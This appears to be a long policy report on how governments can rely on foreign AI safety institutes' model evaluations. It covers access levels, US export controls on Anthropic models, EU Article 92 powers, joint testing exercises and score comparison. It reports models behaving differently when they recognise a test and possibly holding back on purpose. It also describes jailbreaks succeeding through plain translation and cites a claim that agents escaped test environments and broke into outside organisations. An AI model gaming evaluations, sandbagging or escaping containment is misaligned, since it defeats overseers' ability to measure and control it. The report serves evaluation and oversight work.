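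Allies could share in these benefits. The US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have exchanged intelligence for decades through the Five Eyes alliance, so they already have secure networks and staff with security clearances. If CAISI could not publish the results of a test of a model's ability to help make a nerve agent, it might still be able to show them in full to UK AISI.

The best public evidence for this is the joint test of Kimi K3. The two institutes published a single set of findings a week after the model's release, before anyone could download its weights. They disclosed that they ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and that their overall estimate of its hacking ability rested on one benchmark. Publishing joint conclusions suggests considerable trust in each other's work, although the report doesn't show how much either institute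 relied on tests it had not seen.

It is harder to show that the security role caused this cooperation. The two institutes had already tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, when both still had "safety" in their names. UK AISI's security connections have grown since then. For example, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. But its success in finding vulnerabilities may owe more to its larger budget than to these connections. Britain's October partnership with Canada also suggests that allies are forming closer ties.

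Being an ally has not guaranteed access either. The White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, even though the UK is America's closest intelligence partner. A government that treats tests as a security asset can decide to keep them even from allies. The US has also stayed out of a joint test run by other institutes.

Countries outside the Five Eyes alliance have more to lose, and six of the Network's ten members are outside it, including Kenya, Japan and the EU. They aren't entirely shut out, since the EU and the US have had an agreement since 2007 to protect the classified information they exchange. But such an agreement protects only what the US decides to share, and smaller states may have no equivalent.

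There is little direct evidence that the security role has already weakened reliance outside the alliance. No regulator is publicly known to have rejected a CAISI finding because of the institute's remit, but few have had the chance, since hardly any laws yet allow them to accept one. The argument that it does weaken reliance rests mainly on CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation and on how little it publishes about American models. That argument would be much weaker if the administration let CAISI publish its unclassified results on those models, including the unfavourable ones.

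## Getting a model to a foreign government's testers

Before a state can accept a foreign assessment of a closed model, the developer has to give the foreign testers access to it. Events in 2026 showed that the testers may also need the consent of the developer's government.

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of how access determines which governments can test a model. UK AISI published its test results within six days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, and two days after that the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the threat (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). Anthropic denied EU regulators access to the model, although OpenAI offered the EU access to its own latest model, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. An EU official who wanted a government's independent test of Mythos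 Preview would probably have had to use the British one.

### What testers can learn from each level of access

| Access | What it lets testers do | What they can conclude | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the released product as a customer would | What an ordinary user can get from the model, and how easily its safeguards fail | Whether a low score means a weak model or good safeguards |
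| Interface with safeguards reduced or removed | Try dangerous tasks without the model refusing | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Whether more training would bring out more ability, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test |
| Weights (the model's trained parameters) or internal records | Retrain the model, study its internal workings, or read the developer's own test logs | Whether a low score survives a determined effort to raise it, and whether the developer's claims match its records | How the company uses the model from day to day |
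| Staff embedded in the company | Watch development and internal use, and question employees | Whether the developer follows its own safety procedures | What the model can do, unless the embedded staff can also run tests |

Suppose a model completes 2 of 100 simulated break-ins with its safeguards on and 40 with them off. A tester who has only the public interface sees the 2 successes and can't tell this model from one that is bad at hacking. If someone finds a way around the safeguards a month later, the model will complete closer to 40.

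In June 2026, the US government acted against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anyone who judged Fable 5's hacking ability only from its public version would have been measuring mainly the safeguards.

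Testers don't always need the weights to examine a model in depth. A developer can let them retrain the model on the developer's servers, or show them how the model's safeguards work. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2025 working voluntarily with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards, and UK AISI described the developers as providing deep access to their systems.

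Access, like a tester's skill at elicitation, matters most when the score is low. B then needs to know that the testers examined the model without its safeguards, and preferably that they also tried retraining it.

### The dispute between Washington and London

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export of its Mythos and Fable models. The department counted giving a foreign national access to a model as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the US. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's analysis, it was new to treat the model itself as a controlled item and to treat access to it as an export. One of the two legal grounds was the risk that the models would be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the requirement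 covered foreigners of every nationality.

In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Anthropic confirmed that the order applied "inside or outside the United States". It said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the two models off for everyone. According to The National Law Review, Anthropic also called the safeguard problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

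On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

UK AISI had already used both models. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was among "only a handful of organisations" with access before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic would apparently have needed a licence to let the institute repeat a test in late June.

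Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that UK AISI was not one of them, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that month.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express. He added that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reported.

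Anthropic's reason for holding the model back is not publicly known. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access to more "domestic and international partners", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the restriction but had no confirmation, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Russian in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

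On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model, according to Mint. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) suggests that the request covers Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched two days earlier.

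The official's description of a standing policy fits UK AISI's early test of Astra only if American testers had finished with Astra first or the policy had exceptions. Either is possible. The request became public more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic was following an instruction at launch.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph also said that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. The next day, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quoted Narayan as saying that Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access.

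The only model Narayan named as under test was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement left open whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. The request may also have been in force for more or less than the 17 days between the two press reports.

On 13 October, MPs questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). By early December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was offering UK AISI's expertise to other countries and asking developers to work with it, as 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* shows. No published agreement is known to guarantee the institute's access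 to American models.

### What developers fear, and what testers can offer

Theft of the weights is probably the most serious worry, because a thief could run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. Testers can avoid most of this risk by using the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. If they need the weights, they can work on the developer's premises or in a secure facility of their own. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a research programme on protecting weights, run by the science ministry, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. The document is a call for information about technology still in development, so it offers little reassurance yet.

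If an interface has no safeguards, someone who stole a tester's password could use the model for hacking that safeguards would normally block. To reduce this risk, the developer can limit access to named people on particular machines for a few weeks, and cut it off if something looks wrong.

Trade secrets matter more once testers see internal records, which may reveal how a company trains its models. A developer can ask testers to sign confidentiality terms and to read documents on site without copying them. The wording of those terms matters to State B, because the institute should negotiate the right to share results with B before the test, while the developer still wants something from it.

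Testers also have secrets to protect. A government that has written classified questions about biological weapons won't want to send them through a company's servers, where employees might read them. Special hardware that hides the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer may eventually help. Until then, one side usually has to trust the other with its secrets.

A foreign institute can't promise complete secrecy either, because its own country's law may require disclosure. Britain's Freedom of Information Act, for example, covers government departments. It has exemptions for confidential information, commercial interests and national security, but officials must weigh the public interest before using the commercial interests exemption, and a tribunal can overrule them. Parliamentary committees can also ask for documents. A careful developer would want the institute to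 say in advance which exemptions it expects to use and to give notice before releasing anything.

If a model harms someone, a test report might help the victim prove in court that the developer knew about the danger, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer fewer tests. Legislators could reduce this incentive by giving some legal protection to developers that act promptly on a bad result. The test itself can also cause damage. According to IT Pro, Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped testing environments and broke into outside organisations. If that happened during a foreign institute's test, the institute and the developer could settle in their contract how to share the cost, but the contract wouldn't stop the victim from suing either of them.

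Precedent may be the hardest concern to answer. A developer that gives UK AISI a model without safeguards will have to explain why it refuses other governments, including some that might use the model against dissidents or neighbouring countries. UK AISI could help by publishing the conditions it meets, such as strong security, independent oversight and a ban on using models under test for intelligence or military operations. A less trusted government would find it hard to show that it met them too. But the ban is hard to verify. The developer could check its server logs to see what the testers did, but this would also reveal their secret questions.

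None of these precautions deals with export controls. Moving the test to Anthropic's offices in San Francisco would not have avoided the June order, which applied to British testers there too. Only the US government could have solved that problem, and it could do so in future with a standing exemption for named institutes, much like the one it gave to trusted partners on 26 June.

### Asking for access and demanding it

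UK AISI's voluntary agreements have given it early access that many regulators would want. In 2026, Microsoft joined the companies cooperating with it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers also benefit, because the institute finds weaknesses they want to fix before release. A developer that cooperates willingly is also likely to explain its systems and answer questions quickly, which improves the test.

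A developer can end a voluntary arrangement at any time. November's Budget allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing and various cyber defences, according to 10 Downing Street, but the money doesn't oblige any company to hand over a model. The bill MPs have proposed and Australia's planned evaluation duty would both make at least some access compulsory.

The EU already has such a power, in Article 92 of the AI Act. After consulting a board of member states' representatives, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can ask for access through an interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".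 The request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fine for refusing, which is up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. They need relevant expertise and independence from AI developers, but the article doesn't say they must be European. The Commission could apparently appoint evaluators from Britain, which would give a foreign tester compulsory access under EU law. The evaluation would still be the EU's, so the Commission would not be recognising anyone else's results.

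The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. As of December, no evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known. That isn't very surprising after four months, especially as the AI Office is supposed to test a model itself only after finding that documents are insufficient or that a risk is worth investigating.

The Commission probably can't use Article 92 to demand an unreleased model, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer places a model on the market. The Commission also couldn't have forced Anthropic to hand over Mythos Preview in April 2026, partly because its enforcement powers had not begun and partly because Anthropic had not put the model on general sale.

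Any national law would face a similar limit. If Britain had required UK AISI to test every model before its release there, Anthropic could have complied in September by offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, as it did. Such a law can compel only developers that want to sell in the country, and a small country has less leverage over them than the EU.

### If Brussels demands access and Washington forbids it

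In a conflict with Washington, much would depend on whether the US had made a request or given an order. The White House reportedly asked developers in September to keep models from UK AISI. If the AI Office had made a valid demand under Article 92 then, a developer could have complied without breaking any known US law, though doing so might have annoyed an administration it depends on for contracts and licences.

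An order like the one in June would put the developer in a much worse position. Giving EU testers access without a licence would violate US export controls, and wilful violations can carry up to 20 years in prison. Refusing access could lead to an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion for a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion. The developer could ask Washington for a licence and Brussels for more time. If neither agreed, it might withdraw the model from the EU, in which case European users would lose the model and the AI Office still wouldn't get its test.

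Article 92 might offer a way round this, since it seems to let the Commission appoint American experts. They could test the model in the US and send their findings to Brussels, without giving any foreigner access to the model. This would fail if the US also restricted the findings, as it might if they described how to carry out an attack. For less sensitive results, though, it seems better than leaving the developer to obey whichever government threatens it more.

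### Home review first, or everyone at once

Under the policy that the US official described, the home government tests a model first and allies test it afterwards. According to Stan, the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The argument for testing at home first is strongest when a model can find unknown flaws in software, because everyone who has the model before the flaws are fixed is another possible source of a leak. Unlike its allies, the home government can also order the company to make changes. A smaller advantage is that later testers may get a version closer to the one the public will use.

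Supporters of simultaneous access can reply that British and American hospitals often run the same software. If American agencies learn of a flaw first and fix their own systems, attackers may work out the flaw from the fix while Britain is still exposed. The European Commission said of the June restrictions that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika. Two teams working at the same time are also less likely to copy each other's assumptions.

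The effect on time is easier to work out. Suppose a developer has a model ready for testing six weeks before release, the American review takes four weeks, and UK AISI needs three.

| Arrangement | When UK AISI finishes | Time left to fix problems before release |
|---|---|---|
| American review first, then UK AISI | End of week 7 | None; the release comes a week too early |
| Both start together | End of week 3 | Two weeks after the American review ends |
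| UK AISI starts one week later | End of week 4 | Two weeks |

Under the first arrangement, either UK AISI has to drop a third of its test or the developer has to delay the release. If the American review overran by two weeks, UK AISI would have no time to test. Starting both tests together saves three weeks, the length of the shorter test, but the developer has to support two teams at once.

The one-week head start doesn't delay the end of testing in this example, because the British test still ends no later than the American one. A week might be enough for the US to look for flaws that urgently need fixing, which is the purpose the official gave. It would not be enough for a full review, but that purpose doesn't obviously require one to come first.

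A longer first look would be easier to defend if the US sent its test results with the model. UK AISI could then skip what CAISI had tested well and spend its shorter time on the rest. If the results stay secret, the ally can run only a hurried test or none at all, and neither gives a third country much to recognise. Any agreement on a first look should limit it to a fixed number of days, since an open-ended review could use up all the time before release.

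## Checking that test results hold outside the institute that produced them

When B receives a foreign institute's report, it has to work out whether the score reflects the model or the way the institute tested it. Another institute could get a different score on the same tasks because it had a different version of the model, gave the model more time or graded more strictly. B can tell whether any of these explains a difference only if the first institute recorded what it did.

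### What the report must record

| What to record | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, host and settings | The same named model can perform differently after an update, or when another host makes its output more random |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal counts as a failure, so a capable model can look weak |
| Elicitation effort | A tester who tries one simple prompt may miss an ability that a week's work would bring out |
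| Tools and budget | A model that can't run code, or that runs out of tokens, may fail a task it could otherwise finish |
| Number of runs, and how the tester counted them | The best of ten attempts gives a higher score than the average of ten |
| Language | A model may refuse a request in English and comply in Telugu, or misunderstand the Telugu and seem safe |
| Grading method | A lenient grader passes answers that a strict one would fail |
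| Known flaws | A broken task makes the model look worse, and a leaked answer makes it look better |

Standards for this kind of reporting are still new. Adan and colleagues use one called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation's access, resources, independence and openness about methods. B could ask a foreign institute to meet it, but an evaluation that does can still be hard to compare with another.

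### The Network's three joint exercises

Network members have published three exercises in which they tested the same models together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual part of the second exercise, which ran alongside a separate part on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third, which the US did not join.

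| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Institutes | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, sticking to a supplied text, multilingual ability | The US, the UK and Singapore led | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba |
| Multilingual part, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Singapore ran every language; Japan and Australia each repeated one | Ten |
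| Fraud and data leakage, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks per language for agents | Singapore ran the main tests; France and South Korea ran variations | Nine |
| Hacking, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks from two public sets | UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia | Not compared |

The pilot offers B the least. According to Adan and colleagues, its published report names only the three leaders. The report includes results in Swahili and Yoruba, but no African institute had a documented role in analysing them.

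In February 2025, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across the languages. Singapore ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese prompts twice, and considered the results consistent enough to analyze only one run.

The graders were less consistent. The institutes also had a third language model grade the answers, and it disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In four of the ten languages, it disagreed with them on 5% of the answers or less.

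In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human graders found 81 unacceptable and the automatic grader found 41. A state that saw only the automatic grades would have put the failure rate at about 10% instead of 20%. Across the languages, the human and automatic graders disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Japan's team noted that the human graders could see which model had written each answer and what the automatic grader had decided. This may have made the human and automatic grades look more consistent than they were.

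In the fraud and leakage tests that July, the institutes kept the automatic grades off the human graders' main sheet to avoid influencing the graders, who could still look the grades up. One automatic grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Keeping the grades separate may not be the main reason for the larger gap, since judging everything an agent does is harder than judging a single answer. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent could safely send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

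The two models behaved safely in 46% and 23% of these tasks on average. Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, because the institutes ran each model only once in each language. Canada's and France's chapters also give different figures for the first model's overall pass rate in English, 57.1% and 60% respectively. Leaving out eight tasks that graders couldn't judge would be enough to explain the difference, but neither chapter says whether that is the reason.

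### What changed the hacking scores

The hacking tests are closer to what B needs. The EU AI Office was one of the three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). So a regulator with legal powers has already worked from the same starting set-up as a foreign institute. The US did not take part, but the testers used CAISI's version of one of the two task sets.

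The three institutes started with the same tools, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each changed one setting at a time. The country named on a result doesn't always show who did the work. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, four organisations did Australia's technical work on the exercise, including a security company and a university institute.

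The choice of tasks made the most difference. In one group of runs, a model solved 67.5% of the easier tasks and 10.5% of the harder ones. B would learn very little from a report that gave "the hacking score" without naming the tasks.

Changing the prompt had only a small effect. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that prompt changes can significantly affect benchmark results, but here the largest drop for the stronger model was from 67.5% to 62%. The institutes tried only two alternative prompts, so this is only mildly reassuring. Removing one of the tools also had little effect, because the models usually found another way to run their code.

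Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier tasks fell by about 39%. The other model's score barely changed, probably because other settings limited its randomness. The paper's closing summary contradicts its detailed results about which model was sensitive to temperature, so a foreign tester who relied on the summary could adjust the wrong one.

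A model that runs out of tokens won't necessarily do better with a higher limit. One model ran out in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder tasks, but when the institutes doubled the limit, it solved hardly any more tasks. It had mostly been repeating itself. But UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested longer attacks and found no plateau, as performance kept improving with a larger computing budget. No single budget suits every test, so B should ask for the score at several budgets, which would show whether the model was still improving when the tester stopped.

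Some of the failures were probably the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A more capable model might have worked around such problems, but before using the failures as evidence of safety, B would want the testers to check these attempts by hand.

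Seah and colleagues say that the exercise was mainly about testing methods, not the models' scores. It is therefore better evidence of how to run a test than of whether two institutes would get the same result. The main hacking results compare settings and models, but not institutes. For recognition, B would want each institute to test the same model separately and publish its own score, much as laboratories measure trial samples for accreditation.

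Adan and colleagues looked for a later exercise by the Network and found none. Two of its members, Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart, have run a smaller test of their own. They gave agents 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service, to see whether the agents would leak data. Agents sometimes completed a task but mishandled the data, so a report that recorded only task completion would have missed the problem.

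### The American and British tests of 2024

Before the US stepped back from joint exercises, its institute and UK AISI tested two unreleased models together: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. They tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Sonnet's safeguards.

The institutes published one report on each model but worked largely in parallel, each running its own tests. The reports attribute the results to one institute or the other. For example, the US institute ran the test in which o1 attempted 40 hacking tasks ten times each. Neither institute is publicly known to have dropped a test because the other had already run it, or to have formally adopted the other's findings.

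Working this way let the two institutes test more than either could have alone, and each could see the other's findings before the joint report came out. But it was a weak check on either institute's accuracy. If the British hacking score had been much lower than the American one, the British tasks might have been harder. To find out, both institutes would have had to run some of the same tasks.

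### When two institutes get different scores

Suppose institutes in jurisdictions A and B each run the same hacking task 20 times on the same model. The model succeeds in 12 of A's runs and 6 of B's, and B's minister wants to know which institute made a mistake.

Possibly neither did. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of results, gives a p-value of about 0.11. If both set-ups had the same success rate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 11% of the time. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant.

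The test doesn't show that the institutes agree, either. The 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 81% for A's success rate and 12% to 54% for B's. Both set-ups could have a true rate of 45%, or A's could be twice as good at bringing out the model's ability.

Each institute could run the task another 20 times. If each got the same rate as before, the larger sample would make chance a poor explanation for the difference between them. If the new rates were closer together, the extra runs might still not show whether the original difference was due to chance.

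| A's successes | B's successes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.11 |
| 24 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 0.013 |
| 22 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 0.12 |

The institutes should agree on the number of extra runs beforehand. If they keep adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05, they are likely to eventually find a "difference" by luck. Each institute would need about 50 runs for a roughly 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 60% and 30%.

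Running a single task more times can't explain the gap, and the result might apply only to that task. A small shared set of tasks is more useful. Suppose the two institutes choose 30 tasks and run each one once on an open-weight model, which both can download so they know they have the same copy. Their results match on 20 tasks. On nine others, the model succeeds at A's institute and fails at B's, and on the last one the reverse happens.

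If the set-ups were equally good, each of the ten disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B, and the chance of a split at least as lopsided as nine to one would be only about 2%. The institutes therefore have good reason to think that A's set-up gets better performance from the model. They can look for the cause in the nine pairs of transcripts from the tasks where A's did better. B's agent may have lacked a tool, for example, or given up too early. Once they have fixed the problem, the institutes could confirm this on new tasks.

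B's institute shouldn't just multiply its scores by a correction factor. A missing tool might ruin scores on one kind of task and not affect another, so a correction that works for the shared tasks could be wrong for other tasks. The institutes should also keep the shared tasks secret, because a model trained on the answers would score equally well in both set-ups, even if one was worse.

### Results that may not apply in another country

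Even if two institutes get the same score, it may be of little use to a jurisdiction where people will use the model in a different language or for different purposes than those tested.

Language is the best-documented problem. In Japan's part of the February 2025 exercise, attempts to make one model ignore its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. *MAPS* (2025), which introduces a multilingual benchmark for agents, reports that plain translations of English jailbreaks were enough to get past agents' safety mechanisms. Testing a model's safeguards in English is therefore weak evidence of how well they will work in a country where few people will use the model in English.

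A good result in another language can also be misleading. In some of the July 2025 tests, agents seemed safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the results concluded that the agents were often just worse at using the tools they needed to do harm. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. If B accepted the good score as evidence of strong safeguards, it could be unprepared for that change.

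Laws differ too. One prompt in the February exercise was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's team pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so a model that supplied the poem would have failed the test without helping anyone break Canadian law.

Criminals also adapt to the services people use. For the July exercise, Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks that mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service. Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money in the Hindi version, but acknowledged that such substitutions were not always exactly equivalent. A country worried about a particular kind of payment fraud would do better to write a few tasks of its own than to accept a general fraud score from abroad.

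Finally, a company that builds a product on a model may add its own filters or connect it to sensitive systems. The Canadian team also ran the Farsi prompts through a small filtering model, which flagged all the fraud prompts and 96.5% of those involving sensitive information. A product with this filter could behave much more safely than the agents the institutes had tested. But many of the sensitive-information prompts were ordinary requests, so the filter would probably block a lot of legitimate work, and a company might switch it off. B can't learn from the foreign test which version its hospitals or banks will use.

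### Models that recognise a test

Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that frontier models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In some experiments, the model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safer in an institute's tests than it is in use.

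Recognising a test can also make a model behave less safely than it would in real use. In the July 2025 exercise, testers asked an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. The agent did so, but described the task as a simulation and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. In English, the testers noticed at least two cases of such awareness for one model and at least five for the other. They may have missed others, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

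Repeating the test elsewhere doesn't solve this problem. If the model recognises both institutes' tests, the institutes will get the same misleading result, and their agreement will make B more confident in it. More realistic tests should help. Seah and colleagues recommend making simulated tools work like the real ones, partly so that models are less likely to notice the simulation. B should also ask how often the model mentioned being tested, and whether it behaved differently when it did.

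Tests of hacking ability are somewhat less exposed to this, because a model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. A low score could still mean that the model was deliberately holding back. When the finding is that an agent behaves safely, B should also ask for evidence from real use, such as the developer's monitoring records.

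## Deciding without testing capacity of one's own

The checks described so far need people who can read test logs and question a foreign institute about them. Many governments have no such people, no large AI developer at home, and too small a market for a foreign developer to fear losing it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, each of which must govern models made "by companies it cannot license or tax". The sample includes the EU and Britain, which at least have testers and so are in a stronger position than a country like Ghana.

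### Six choices

| Choice | What it costs | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on one foreign institute | Some staff time | A published report, or an agreement to share results | The institute may lose access or stop publishing |
| Compare several institutes | More staff time | Someone who can work out why two scores differ | Closed models seldom have a second public report |
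| Join a regional body | A share of its budget | Neighbours who agree on priorities and keep paying | The strongest member may do the testing and set the agenda |
| Hire a private evaluator | Fees and computing | A right to the full report, and the developer's help if the model is closed | A small state can offer the developer little in return |
| Test only local concerns | A small team and rented access to the model | A precise question and people who know the local languages | It gives little information about the most dangerous abilities |
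| Leave it to developers | Almost nothing | A duty to disclose results, if the state wants to see them | Developers judge their own products |

A state can and probably should combine these options. Comparing institutes' results helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. If two institutes each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, both will miss it only 9% of the time if their errors are independent. If they use the same weak method, the figure could be as high as 30%. For now, comparison works best for Chinese open-weight models, which UK AISI and CAISI have both tested.

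Sharing an institute would spread the cost. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) puts the average budget of the existing institutes at $10 million. Split equally among the African Union's 55 members, that would be about $180,000 each, although UK AISI spends several times the average. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, propose an African institute that would test locally developed models and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones. They also propose an annual African Union forum that would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the continent. This could give small states some bargaining power, which technical training would not provide.

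Southeast Asia has gone further on paper. In October 2025 the members of ASEAN, the regional association, set up an AI Safety Network, which Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes as voluntary. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists its tasks as pooling expertise, guiding policy, promoting good practice and working with outside partners, but not running a laboratory. However, a cooperation text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications mentions an ASEAN programme on safety testing. In November 2026 Australia's prime minister announced a package with ASEAN that includes developing AI safety standards, but he gave little detail on funding or implementation, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks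 to US and China* (2026).

If ASEAN members started testing models together, Singapore would probably do much of the work. It has the experience, and in October 2026 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on evaluating the company's models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. But Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is a major investor in Anthropic, so neighbouring countries would want to know how Singapore keeps its testers separate from that investment.

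Private evaluators can test a public model for anyone who pays, but the computing alone can be expensive. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, which would help a ministry choose one. Schwab and colleagues reported in August 2026 that neither bill had passed.

Many states already leave much of the evaluation to developers and the businesses that use their models. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 provide for self-assessment and only six are in binding law. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority. A state that chooses this option might therefore not know what the developer found.

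A country that can't test AI systems itself can improve its position by using its power over its own banks, hospitals and ministries. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, has issued guidance that calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of financial firms' AI suppliers every year. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, argues that suppliers should hand over test evidence to the institutions that use their systems. A small country can't force OpenAI to do this, but it can forbid its banks to buy from a supplier that refuses.

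### Taking part in tests without controlling them

In a study published in November 2026, Adan and colleagues examined whether joining other countries' tests builds capacity. They searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African AI evaluations conducted between November 2022 and December 2025. They examined 47 of more than 200 sources in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

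For each project, they asked who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the computing, data, money and access to models. They also looked at the terms of access, whether the evaluation suited its purpose, and whether the team could publish and repeat its work without anyone's permission.

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
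|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or African teams in part | Outsiders | Kenya's part in two of the Network's exercises; a US-led study of medical AI; a Spanish-led study of fetal scans | None or minimal for Kenya; not assessed for the other two |
| African teams | Outsiders, or no computing used | Three language benchmarks; two reviews that ran no models | Partial for the benchmarks; the reviewers controlled only their own analysis |
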